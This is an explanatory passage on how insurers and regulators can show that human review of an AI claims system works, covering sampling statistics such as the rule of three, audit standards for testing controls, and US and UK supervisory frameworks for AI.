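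This approach answers the objection fairly well, because several people can have different duties. Neither a reviewer who approves a decision in five seconds nor an executive who provides too few staff can excuse their own failure by blaming the other.

However, regulators have brought few cases like Abarca's, and a manager may respond to the threat by collecting paperwork instead of fixing the system. A firm could also create a moral crumple zone higher up by naming a "head of AI" who has no budget and can't switch anything off.

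Dividing responsibility between companies can also leave victims without full compensation. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had often breathed in asbestos at several jobs, and nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable only for its share of the exposure. If one employer had gone bankrupt, the victim lost that share. Within months, Parliament changed the law for mesothelioma so that victims could recover the full amount from any responsible employer. A claimant with a flooded kitchen would likewise want the full amount from her insurer, however the insurer and its software provider split the cost.

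### Testing whether a person had control

Before making someone responsible for an outcome, an organisation should write down what information they have, how much time they have to use it, how skilled they are, and what authority they have to act.

| Person | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewer with a full queue | The claim file, but no error patterns | 65 seconds | Experienced, but misses many subtle errors | Can change one claim |
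| Claims system owner | Denial rates, overrides, complaints | Weeks, while wrongful denials continue | Must be able to read the figures | Must be able to stop the system alone |
| Uber's operator | A clear view of the road, but no early warning | Two to four seconds if attentive | Three weeks of training and 73 trips on the route | Could brake or steer; couldn't add a second operator |
| Uber's managers | Video of operators and known phone violations | Months | Little background in safety management | Could restore the second operator |
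| Lawyer signing a filing | Every citation can be looked up | Usually hours or days | Trained to do exactly this | Can decline to sign |

If one of the four is missing, the organisation can supply it or give the responsibility to somebody who already has what is missing. The claims reviewer with a full queue lacks time, and only the executive can pay for more. Until the executive does so, the executive should answer for errors that the rushed reviewer misses.

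The entries need evidence, such as recorded review times and results from seeded errors, because a job description can give anyone authority on paper. To check the system owner's authority, the company can hold a drill in which the owner has to stop the system without asking permission.

Someone can have all four and still not use them. The test shows whether a person could have changed the outcome, and the organisation then has to find out what they did.

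The best time to fill in the table is before anything goes wrong. Htin warns that after an accident, people tend to assume somebody must have neglected a precaution, and a reviewer who had a minute to look at a photograph may then seem to have had every chance to spot the problem. The organisation should also revisit the table whenever it changes the job. When Uber removed the second operator, the remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside them to notice a lapse, but was still responsible for preventing a crash.

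## What a spot-check can and cannot show

An executive who won't pay for 17 reviewers may tell the existing three to check some claims properly and let the rest go through. Suppose the claims company has them check 5% of recommendations, or 250 a week. At six minutes each, the checks take 25 of the reviewers' 90 hours. One week, they report finding no errors.

The other 4,750 recommendations took effect without anyone looking at them. What the company can conclude about them depends on how it chose the 250 and how many errors its reviewers would have noticed.

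### Choosing the 250 claims

The population is the whole set of cases someone wants to draw a conclusion about, here the week's 5,000 recommendations. The sample is the part they examine.

In a random sample, software picks the claims so that each one has the same 5% chance of selection. Nobody's preferences affect the choice, so the company can calculate how far the sample's error rate is likely to be from the rate for all claims. Picking claims without a plan, which auditors call haphazard selection, isn't random, and people who do it tend to avoid thick files. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish audit regulator's version of an international standard, rules it out for statistical sampling.

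The company could also take every 20th claim from a random starting point. This usually works just as well, unless the list has a pattern that matches the interval. If the software takes claims from 20 branch offices in strict rotation, the whole sample comes from one branch. Taking the first 250 claims on Monday is worse, because neighbouring claims tend to resemble each other and a fault that starts on Tuesday won't appear in the sample.

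A hand-picked sample is useful for finding errors, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are. If an experienced reviewer picks out 50 suspicious claims from 5,000 and ten are wrong, the company has found ten errors worth fixing, but it can't conclude that 20% of its decisions are wrong. If all 50 had been right, it would still know little about the other 4,950.

For a stratified sample, the company divides the population into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. IAASA warns that the results from one stratum apply only to that stratum. In the redesigned queue, for example, reviewers check all 200 recommended denials and a random 100 of the 4,800 recommended payments. Suppose they find 30 wrong denials and two wrong payments. The 30 wrong denials are a complete count, and two wrong payments in 100 scale up to about 96 in 4,800. The best estimate is therefore 126 errors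 in all 5,000 recommendations, or 2.5%. The error rate in the 300 checked claims, about 11%, doesn't apply to the whole queue because two-thirds of those claims were denials, which were wrong more often.

The estimate of 96 wrong payments is very uncertain. The Wilson formula that the company used for its seeded errors gives a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 7%, or 26 to 336 wrong payments. Designs with many strata are harder to analyse than this one. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) says US federal auditors should generally consult a sampling specialist when applying complex statistical concepts.

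However a sample is chosen, it can't include cases missing from the list it is drawn from. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, gives an example in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. An auditor who samples the purchases a company recorded can't find the ones it left out of its accounts. Likewise, if the claims software loses a form before making a recommendation, no sample of recommendations will include that claim. Finding it would mean starting from the forms that claimants sent in.

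### The rule of three

Suppose the 250 claims were a true random sample and the reviewers found no errors. The error rate across the whole population of claims could still be above zero, because the reviewers may have drawn only correct claims by chance.

To find out how much higher, let *p* be the share of all recommendations that are wrong. A randomly chosen recommendation is right with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company wants the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. By convention, "reasonably compatible" means that a clean sample would turn up at least 5% of the time, so the limit is where

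**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

**p ≈ 3/n**

The rule of three puts the limit for 250 claims at 3/250, or 1.2%. At 5,000 recommendations a week, that is up to 60 wrong decisions.

The company can't confidently rule out any number of errors up to the limit of about 60. If there were more, a clean sample would be unlikely. The limit isn't an estimate, so it gives the company no reason to think that there are probably 60 errors.

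Doctors use the same rule for complications that haven't happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to remind surgeons of it when some were reporting keyhole operations without any deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 60 operations can't rule out a death rate of 5%. Eypasch and colleagues give the formula for samples of more than 30, because the approximation is less accurate for smaller ones.

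The sample has to be random, and the limit covers only the week the claims came from. If the provider updates the software on Saturday, the company needs a new sample. The errors don't have to be spread evenly through the week, because every claim is equally likely to be drawn. The formula treats each draw as if it came from the full 5,000, although nobody checks the same claim twice. Correcting for this lowers the limit only slightly, from 60 to 58.

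If the reviewers find errors, the limit rises to about 1.9% for one error in 250, 2.5% for two and 4.2% for five. When 2% of recommendations are wrong, the company should expect five errors in the sample, so even a typical sample cannot rule out that the AI is making more than 200 errors a week.

### When the checker misses the error

The 1.2% limit also assumes that a reviewer recognises every error in the sample. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

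The company can adjust the limit if it knows its reviewers' detection rate, *d*, from seeded errors. An error shows up in the results only if the recommendation is wrong and the reviewer notices, which happens with probability *dp*. A clean sample therefore puts a limit of 3/*n* on *dp*, and the limit on the error rate itself is

**p ≈ 3/(dn)**

If reviewers catch half of the errors they see, the limit doubles to 2.4%, or 120 wrong decisions a week. At the 70% catch rate the company measured, the limit is about 1.7%, or 86 wrong decisions a week. Using the 70% rate assumes reviewers find the AI's real errors as easily as the seeded ones.

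The company should also ask how likely reviewers were to find no errors in the sample. In the running example, 2% of recommendations are wrong. If reviewers caught every error, they would find none in 250 claims only 0.6% of the time (0.98²⁵⁰). If they caught half the errors, they would find none 8% of the time, and if they caught a fifth, 37%. So a company with good reason to believe that its AI is wrong about 2% of the time should test its reviewers after a week in which they find no errors.

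### Small groups and short faults

The company can learn almost nothing about a small group of claims from a sample that works well for the whole population. Suppose 100 of the weekly claims come from people with an unusual type of policy, and the AI gets 20% of those claims wrong. A 5% sample would include about five of them, and the chance that the AI got all five right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In about one week out of three, the company would find no errors in this group.

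If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the chance of finding nothing rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. When they do find one, it looks like any other mistake, because they would expect a few errors in the 250 anyway.

Continuing the checks for longer would make the company more likely to find an error. After four weeks, it would have checked about 20 claims from the group, and the chance that the AI had decided all of them correctly is only about 1%. But by then the AI would have made 80 wrong decisions about these customers, and the sample would have included about four of them. Sampling the group separately would be quicker. If the company checked 14 of the group's claims a week instead of five, it would have a 96% chance of drawing at least one error in the first week, with less than an hour of extra work.

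The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for side effects in patients of a particular age or sex. Five claims are too few for the shortcut, but solving (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of 45% on the error rate. So five correct decisions in a row are compatible with a group in which nearly half the decisions are wrong.

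That figure is easy to misuse. If the company ranked its customer groups by their upper limits and sent reviewers to those with the highest, it would always pick the smallest groups, even if the AI handled them perfectly. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately conservative upper limit can backfire when somebody uses it in a later decision, and recommends combining the sample with whatever else is already known. The claims company could start from how the AI performed on similar policies last year, and say openly that it did so.

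A spot-check can easily miss a short-lived fault. Suppose a faulty data feed makes 1% of Tuesday's 1,000 claim recommendations wrong, and somebody fixes the feed overnight. If the company samples 50 of Tuesday's claims, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that all 50 recommendations are right, and then even perfect reviewers would find nothing wrong. Samples from later days won't include the errors, and the ten people affected will still have the wrong decision.

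The company would have to check about 260 of the day's 1,000 claims to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those ten errors. At six minutes each, that takes 26 hours, and the three reviewers have 18 hours a day between them. A fault that lasts only a short time is better left to automated tests and to whoever supervises the system.

### What a fixed percentage buys

The rule of three doesn't include the size of the population. According to the PCAOB's standard, the number of items in the population has virtually no effect on the sample size an auditor needs, unless the population is very small. If a random sample of 250 claims contains no errors, it supports an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate, whether it came from 5,000 claims or 50,000.

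So a rule such as "we review 5%" gives very different results at different volumes:

| Cases a week | 5% sample | Limit on the error rate if the sample is clean | Wrong decisions at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 45% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6% | 60 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 1.2% | 60 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 0.12% | 60 |

The last column shows that the percentage of decisions checked limits how many people could be affected by wrong ones. Except in very small populations, if a 5% sample contains no errors, there could still be up to about 60 wrong decisions, however many decisions there are in total. For a 10% sample, the figure is about 30. The limit on the error rate depends instead on the number of decisions checked.

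Insurance Thought Leadership argues that if an insurer cuts the share of decisions it reviews from 10% to 5% as its volume grows from 1,000 to 5,000, the control gets weaker while the paperwork still shows human review. This is only partly right, because the insurer now checks 250 cases instead of 100 and can estimate the error rate more precisely. A sample with no errors supports an upper limit of 1.2% on that rate, instead of 3%. But the number of decisions that nobody reviews rises from 900 to 4,750, and the number that could be wrong despite a clean sample doubles.

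Insurance Thought Leadership's main objection, that no percentage suits every decision, holds either way. A company should first decide what error rate it could accept for a particular kind of decision, then work out the sample size. The limit should be much lower for wrongly accusing somebody of fraud than for overpaying for a broken window.

To support a limit of 0.5%, for example, the claims company would need 600 clean cases if its reviewers caught every error, and about 860 if they caught 70%. At six minutes each, 860 reviews take 86 hours, or almost the reviewers' whole week. The company could spread them over four weeks and check 215 a week, as long as the software and the mix of claims stayed the same. The limit would then apply only to the month as a whole, and the company wouldn't have it until the month ended.

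### Right outputs, a low error rate and a working control

After a week in which its spot-checks found no errors, the company might tell its board that the AI's decisions were right, that the error rate is low or that human oversight works. Each of these claims needs different evidence, though people often treat them as interchangeable.

The first statement is true of the 250 claims if the reviewers judged them correctly. It doesn't matter how the company chose those claims, as long as it draws no conclusions about the others.

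The second covers all 5,000 recommendations, so the company needs a random sample, an upper limit on the error rate and a detection rate for its reviewers. It can then defend a statement such as "We are 95% confident that fewer than 2.4% of last week's recommendations were wrong, assuming our reviewers catch half of the errors they see", although this is less attractive than "our AI is accurate".

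The third is about what the reviewers would do if the AI were wrong. Finding that the decisions were right doesn't show this, just as the absence of a fire doesn't show that a smoke alarm works. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, requires the auditor to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from finding no errors in the accounts.

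The rule makes sense because reviewers who do nothing can still appear to have a perfect record. Suppose the three reviewers approve everything without looking, and an outsider then checks 60 random final decisions. Since the AI is right 98% of the time, the probability that all 60 are right is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%.

The PCAOB judges how serious a weakness in a control is by whether it could let errors through, even if none have got through yet. If the reviewers' screen stopped showing photographs for a week, the control would be faulty even if every decision that week happened to be right.

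A spot-check also doesn't protect the people whose claims it leaves out. The PCAOB separates preventive controls, which stop errors from happening, from detective controls, which find errors that have already happened. A check made after the letters have gone out can only be detective. On average, a 5% sample contains five of the week's 100 errors. The company can reopen those five claims, but the other 95 errors stand unless it uses what it found to search for similar cases.

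### What auditors require when they test a control

Suppose the claims company wants to show that its reviewers follow the procedure for denials. Before approving a denial, a reviewer must open the policy and the photographs and record the evidence that decided the claim. At 200 denials a week, there are 800 reviews in four weeks. The auditing standards require several decisions before anyone looks at a file.

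The company has to define the population, which here is all 800 reviews by every reviewer on every day. IAASA expects auditors to check that the population is complete, so the list should come from the software's records and not from a manager who might leave out the week of the storm. The PCAOB prefers a method that can select items from the whole period.

The company then has to define a deviation, which is a case where somebody didn't carry out the control as prescribed, such as a denial that the reviewer approved without opening the photographs or without recording any evidence. A missing record also counts as a deviation, because otherwise the worst reviews, which leave the fewest traces, would drop out of the results. If a customer withdrew a claim before review, the procedure never applied to it, so the company can replace it with another.

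The company next sets a tolerable rate, the highest rate of deviations it could accept and still rely on the control. PCAOB suggests that 5% or less might be reasonable for an auditor who relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more for one who has other evidence. In its example, an auditor with a tolerable rate of 5% who finds no deviations in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a higher true rate is acceptably low. This matches the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. PCAOB leaves the case of a single deviation to judgement, but the same arithmetic gives an upper limit of about 8% for the true rate. That is above the tolerable 5%, so the company should check more reviews before relying on the control.

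These percentages apply to skipped steps, not to wrong decisions. The PCAOB notes that a payment without the required approval may still be a proper payment, so the error rate is normally lower than the rate of skipped steps. A company that applied the 5% figure to the AI's recommendations would accept 250 wrong decisions a week, and its AI, with 100, would pass easily.

Finally, the company has to decide how it will respond to failures. IAASA requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of each deviation. If two reviews done late on a Friday show no sign that the reviewer opened the photographs, the company should check the other late Friday reviews. It can't just assume the two were isolated mistakes. IAASA allows an auditor to treat a deviation as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work has shown with a high degree of certainty that it isn't representative.

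The quality of each check matters as much as the number. AS 2201 ranks four kinds of test from weakest to strongest: asking people what they do, watching them do it, inspecting the documents and redoing the work. Asking alone is never enough. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) says that only verifying that somebody signed off a review provides "little or no evidence" that the review works. The alert describes auditors getting the information the reviewer had, repeating the analysis and comparing the results, then looking at what the reviewer did about any problems.

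For the claims company, this means having somebody outside the team redo the 60 sampled reviews without seeing the original answers. That is much better evidence than 60 approvals in a log, but only the reviews that contain an error test whether reviewers catch errors. About 15% of the denials are wrong, so the sample includes only about nine such reviews. Even if the reviewers caught all nine errors, their true detection rate could be as low as 72%, because reviewers with that rate would catch all nine about 5% of the time (0.72⁹). If they caught 60 seeded errors out of 60, the same calculation would put the rate above 95%.

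### The case for sampling

Sampling is an accepted method despite these limits. PCAOB's sampling standard, which dates from 1983, allows some uncertainty because examining everything takes time and money. Auditors have to weigh both against the harm a wrong conclusion could do. If no uncertainty is acceptable, they have to examine every item, which PCAOB considers seldom necessary.

Reviewers can examine every item and still get the wrong answer. Auditors distinguish sampling risk, the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, from nonsampling risk, which includes the chance of failing to recognise an error in an item they examine. If the three reviewers spend 65 seconds on each of the 5,000 claims, they eliminate sampling risk but will miss many errors. In the same 90 hours, they could spend 12 minutes on each of 450 randomly chosen claims. They would correct fewer decisions but learn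 much more about how often the AI is wrong.

A spot-check is more useful if the company decides in advance how it will respond to the result. Suppose it commits to reviewing all of the AI's recommendations before they take effect whenever a weekly sample of 250 contains ten or more errors. At the usual 2% error rate, the sample contains five errors on average and reaches ten by chance in about 3% of weeks. If the error rate triples to 6%, the sample reaches ten about 93% of the time. If the rate only doubles, the chance is a little over half, so the company might need a second or third week to notice.

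Those figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch half, the chance of noticing a tripled error rate in any one week drops from 93% to about 22%. The company could lower the trigger to six errors, but it would then get more false alarms if its reviewers improved.

The precedent from auditing has limits, though. Auditors rarely rely on a sample alone. They weigh it against other evidence, and they individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as a single large balance. They also want to know whether the accounts as a whole are materially wrong. In a PCAOB example, an auditor checks one item in 20, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects $60,000 for the whole account. If the limit for error in that account is far enough above $60,000, the auditor can accept the account.

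For a claims company, an overpayment to one household doesn't make up for a wrongful denial to another, and a £400 claim that would be trivial in the accounts may matter a great deal to the person who made it. The company should therefore be wary of value-weighted sampling, which auditors find efficient, because it gives larger amounts a greater chance of selection and would seldom pick the £400 claim. The company can still combine methods as auditors do, by having a person review every accusation of fraud and every large denial, and sampling the rest at random.

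The table assumes that every check comes back clean and, where the reviewers' own judgement matters, that they recognise every error they see.

| Sample design | Claim that a clean result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 250 claims that a manager picked, or the first 250 on Monday | Those 250 decisions were right | The other 4,750 |
| Every denial above £10,000 | All the large denials were right | Smaller denials and all payments |
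| 250 random claims out of 5,000 | Fewer than 1.2% of that week's recommendations were wrong (2.4% if reviewers catch half of the errors) | Small groups, short faults and later weeks |
| 60 random claims from each customer group | In each group, fewer than 5% of recommendations were wrong | Rarer errors, and groups that nobody thought to separate |
| 60 random reviews, checked against the written procedure | Reviewers departed from the procedure in fewer than 5% of reviews | Whether following the procedure catches errors |
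| 60 seeded errors at random times | Reviewers catch more than 95% of errors like these | Unfamiliar kinds of error, and claims that never reach a reviewer |

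## Showing a regulator's examiner that oversight works

Suppose the claims company sells home insurance in the United States, and an examiner from a state insurance department wants to know how it controls its AI. The company's board may have been satisfied to hear that humans review 5% of the recommendations. The examiner can ask for the records behind that statement. State regulators have spent 2026 testing a shared set of questions for this purpose.

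### Optional questions backed by existing powers

The questions come from the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a draft published in August 2026 by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. Its four questionnaires, called exhibits, are for examiners to use alongside the NAIC's existing handbooks. The exhibits are optional, and the handbooks take priority where the two differ. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the Supplement isn't a certification programme, a rating system or a new insurance law.

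The insurer can't ignore the questions, though. States send them under their existing powers to examine insurers, and ordinary insurance law, including the rules on unfair claims settlement, applies to decisions made with AI. Roughly half the states have also adopted the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI, according to Mondaq. The bulletin has its own list of what a department may request in an investigation.

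Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began a pilot in March 2026. Minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) record that some states used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. Each state could change the questions or add its own. The pilot was due to run until September, and the working group used the feedback to revise the document.

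The August draft was version 5.0. By November the group had reached version 7.0, which it planned to propose for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in Dallas from 14 to 17 November. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), published the day after the meeting ended, still describes adoption as planned. Adoption would make the Supplement more widely used, but each state would still decide when to use it.

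### What goes in the four exhibits

In Exhibit A, the insurer counts the AI systems it uses in each part of the business, such as marketing, claims and fraud detection. It reports how many models directly affect consumers and how many could have a material financial impact, and supplies an inventory. If the answers show that the insurer's use of AI is limited or low-risk, the examiner may stop there.

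Exhibit B covers how the insurer governs its AI. Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models, including each one's version, limitations, monitoring and last test date. Exhibit D covers the data that go into the models and lists two dozen types, including aerial images, job history and voice analysis.

The claims company could go wrong in several places before anyone asks about its reviewers. One is the risk rating. Regulators want to know the inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls, as NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a staff summary of the August changes, emphasises. So the company can't rate its claims system as low-risk because people check some of the output. (The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI take the same view of human involvement.)

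Under the August definitions, an AI system "augments" a decision if it suggests an answer to a person who then decides, and "automates" it if no person intervenes. If reviewers check 250 of the 5,000 weekly recommendations, the other 4,750 are automated decisions, even if the software labels them recommendations. A company that thinks of its software as making recommendations will be inclined to write only "augment", but it should report both uses and how many claims fall under each.

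The draft's financial definitions are a weaker point. It defines materiality as the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's finances, and inherent risk as the risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting. Wrongly refusing forty families' claims for burst pipes would barely affect either measure, and would save the company money in the short run. Exhibit A partly makes up for this by separately counting models that affect consumers. But insurers set their own criteria for high-risk models, and the draft tells them to consider materiality in setting them. An examiner who cares about claimants should check how the company rated its claims model before accepting that it doesn't belong in Exhibit C.

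### Questions about the reviewers

Exhibit B has a narrative form and a checklist form. In the August draft's narrative form, examiners ask about AI systems that directly affect consumers. The insurer's answer should cover whether there is a human in the loop, whether the system handles a high volume of transactions, how the company finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The NAIC added these details after feedback from the pilot.

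The examiner learns more by asking these questions together than separately. The claims company could truthfully say that it had cut no reviewers, because it had three before the AI arrived and still has three. But those three now face five times as many recommendations. If the examiner also asks how many hours they have for reviewing, the examiner can calculate that they don't have time to check everything properly.

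The checklist in the August draft has no equivalent question. An insurer can complete it by citing policies on training, complaints, vendors and other topics without mentioning human review. An examiner who sends only the checklist would have to add the question.

Version 7.0 goes further, with guidance on judging a human in the loop, particularly where AI agents carry out tasks by themselves. Legal 500 describes three things for regulators to consider:

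- whether the reviewer can genuinely overturn or change a decision, or pass it to somebody more senior, and whether the insurer has records of reviewers overriding the AI;
- whether the reviewer has the experience and qualifications to evaluate how the AI tool performs;
- whether the design of the review supports effective oversight, and whether the insurer can show that it works through measures such as override and escalation rates.

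The wording on authority improves on a job description because a company can't satisfy it with a power nobody has ever used. Training records and results from seeded errors would be better evidence that the claims company's reviewers are qualified than their employment histories, because a person with 20 years in claims may know very little about where this particular software fails.

The choice of measures for the review process is less convincing. Reviewers who find every error can have the same override rate as reviewers who override at random. Escalation rates have the same flaw, since a reviewer can escalate the wrong cases. The words "such as" show that these measures are only examples, so the claims company should offer a better one, its detection rate, with the confidence interval and the results for each level of difficulty.

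Examiners are also meant to ask for supporting documents to corroborate what managers tell them, but the Supplement doesn't set a standard for how much evidence is enough. The working group chose not to adopt the formal evidence frameworks that several commenters on the drafts had proposed. It left examiners to consult the existing handbooks when deciding whether they could rely on a conversation alone. The US auditing standard for internal controls is stricter and never lets an auditor rely on inquiry alone.

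There is a reasonable case for leaving this open, since an insurer that uses AI to sort its post shouldn't have to produce the same evidence as one that uses it to refuse claims. But one examiner could accept an explanation from a claims company that another would reject. The company won't know in advance which examiner it will get, so it should prepare for the stricter one.

### "Humans review 5%"

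The examiner interviews the claims manager, who says that humans review 5% of the AI's recommendations. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group in August that the most consistent answer he gets to questions about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He mostly hears this in conversation and hasn't seen much documentation.

The examiner starts by asking how the company chose the 250 claims. The manager produces the written policy, which requires staff to review 5% of recommendations each week. The policy shows only what should have happened, so the company also needs the full list of that week's 5,000 recommendations, with the 250 marked, and the settings the selection software used.

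Software that draws a random sample can start from a recorded number, and anyone who runs it with the same number and list gets the same sample. The examiner can therefore repeat the draw. If a different 250 claims come out, somebody may have swapped some of them afterwards. The examiner should also compare the list with the claim forms that customers sent in, in case any are missing.

Next, the examiner asks what the reviewers found. A log with 250 approvals and no reasons is nearly useless, because a reviewer who never opened a file would leave the same log. The company should have a record of each reviewer's decisions, the evidence behind them and a count of the errors by type.

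Suppose the records cover a 13-week quarter in which reviewers checked 3,250 recommendations and found 46 (1.4%) that were wrong, and a second person confirmed those errors. Since the reviewers catch about 70% of seeded errors, the examiner can estimate the AI's real error rate by dividing 1.4% by 0.7, which gives about 2%, or 100 wrong recommendations a week. Random variation in the sample alone could put the weekly figure anywhere from about 75 to 135, and the 70% is also uncertain.

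The AI probably made around 1,300 wrong recommendations over the quarter, and the spot-checks found 46 of them. This estimate is uncomfortable for the company, but the manager can now say roughly how often the system is wrong. Reporting that "humans review 5%" wouldn't show this, even with a random sample.

The examiner then asks what changed because of those 46 errors. The manager offers the minutes of a monthly meeting where a committee "noted" the error rate, and a dashboard that shows the rate weekly. Imsirovic told the regulators that a dashboard that never leads to a change is weak evidence. When a model drifts or produces poor results, he would look for a resulting decision, such as a new threshold, a limit on the model's use or more human review.

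A better answer follows one error from beginning to end. Suppose a reviewer found that the AI had wrongly recommended denying a claim for a sudden leak in an older home. The system owner searched the other denials from the same software version and found 40 wrong ones. The provider corrected the software, and the company tested the correction on old claims and paid the 40 claimants. These steps leave separate records, made by different people on different dates, so it would be hard to invent the whole story the week before an examination.

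The examiner should pick which error to follow, because the company will pick the one it handled best. The examiner can also start with a policyholder's complaint, such as one about a refused claim for a leak, and check whether the company ever identified the fault behind it. State insurance departments receive these complaints directly, so the company doesn't control which ones they hold.

Imsirovic suggested that a company should be able to show an example of a person challenging or changing the AI's result, or stopping the process. This is a sensible minimum, but one example proves only that a reviewer was able to do it once. The 46 confirmed errors and the detection rate show how much the reviewers usually catch.

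Finally, the examiner asks who could have stopped the system during the four weeks when it was wrongly denying claims. The company should be able to name the system owner, show that their account has permission to switch the software off, and produce the log of a drill in which they did so, including how long the shutdown took and what happened to the waiting claims. An organisational chart with a head of AI on it is not enough, because it doesn't show that anyone could switch the software off.

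If the provider runs the software on its own computers, the company also needs the contract. Version 7.0 includes questions about how an insurer gets enough evidence to monitor a third-party model's risk and how it learns of material changes or incidents. Imsirovic warned that the right to test a vendor's system and advance notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other controls. A company that discovers this during an examination has little bargaining power because it has already signed the contract.

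| The examiner's question | Records that answer it | Records that don't |
|---|---|---|
| How did you choose the cases? | The full list of recommendations, the settings for the random draw, and a comparison with the forms received | A policy that requires a 5% review |
| What did the reviewers find? | Decisions with reasons, confirmed errors by type, and results from seeded errors | A log of approvals, or an override rate alone |
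| What changed? | One error traced through the search for similar cases, the correction, the retest and the payments | Minutes in which a committee noted the figures |
| Who could stop the system? | A named owner, their access rights, and the log of a drill | An organisational chart or a job description |

### Records the company can't make later

Much of this evidence exists only if the company saved it at the time. Once the provider replaces a version of the software, the company may not be able to find out what that version would have recommended or what the reviewer's screen showed. Insurance Thought Leadership suggests that an insurer should be able to say which model and version produced a recommendation, and what information was available to the system and the reviewer.

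For each reviewed claim, the claims company should keep the software version, the recommendation, the documents the reviewer opened, their decision and reason, the time they took and the letter that went out. For the 4,750 claims that nobody reviewed, it should keep the software version, the recommendation and the outcome. Without those records, it couldn't have searched for the other leak claims that were wrongly denied.

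The company also needs an index, because an examiner who has to search 900 pages for the results of a drill may reasonably doubt that anyone at the company reads those pages. In the August draft's checklist, insurers cite the document and page that support each answer.

The company should also stop saying only that "humans review 5%", which could lead the examiner to assume that the review works and later feel misled. The manager could instead say that reviewers check a random 250 recommendations a week, that they catch about 70% of the errors planted to test them, and that the AI is probably wrong about 2% of the time. The examiner may well decide that this isn't good enough for denials. But they would then be discussing how well the review works, and the company could propose having a person review every denial before the letter goes out.

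### Bank examiners and the UK

State bank regulators have a similar tool, the AI Supervisory Framework, which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released on 16 September 2026. It is mainly for examining state-chartered banks and other state-licensed lenders and financial firms. Mondaq's *State Financial Regulators Release AI Supervisory Framework* describes an examiner's guide, a work programme, supplements for nonbank firms and a worksheet for rating the risk of each use of AI. Like the insurance Supplement, the framework is discretionary and creates no new legal requirements.

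The guide's most useful idea is that when a bank denies using AI or gives an unclear answer, examiners consider checking its lists of vendors, software and approved tools, and any recent product changes, before they move on. A bank could easily give a wrong answer in good faith if a supplier had added an AI model to its lending software in an update. The loan officer who refused the self-employed plumber might not know that a model was involved.

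The document list includes inventories, risk assessments, reports to the board, vendor oversight, and testing and validation materials, so much of the claims company's file would also suit a bank examiner. Alabama plans to use the framework in scheduled examinations from 2027 (Sheppard, 2026, *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations*), although the state told bank chief executives in a letter that it isn't a mandatory checklist. Connecticut's banking department issued its own guidance in September and has confirmed that it plans to review firms' AI systems and how firms govern them (Legal 500, 2026, *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions*).

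The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how insurers and lenders treat their customers, has relied on general rules. In September 2025, it said it didn't plan to add regulations for AI. Its existing rules already require insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. Under its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and monitor whether customers get them, including whether some groups do worse than others. A firm's board must review the results at least once a year.

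An FCA supervisor could therefore begin by asking why claimants in older homes were refused so much more often. This gets to the harm faster than a governance questionnaire, and a firm can't satisfy the Consumer Duty by describing its reviewers. But a British claims company has to work out for itself what evidence would show that its reviewers are effective, while an American one has a list of questions to prepare for. The Senior Managers regime also gives whoever is responsible for claims a personal reason to get this right.

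### The Earnest settlement

No regulator had publicly reported a formal enforcement action under an adopted insurance bulletin by the first quarter of 2026, according to Optro's *NAIC AI Model Bulletin* (2026). The closest example comes from lending. In July 2025, the student loan company Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's allegations about the company's use of AI and other lending practices.

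The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects on different groups of applicants. One model used the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest also had a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Under the settlement, Earnest must test its models, maintain a system for governing them and report to the attorney general's office.

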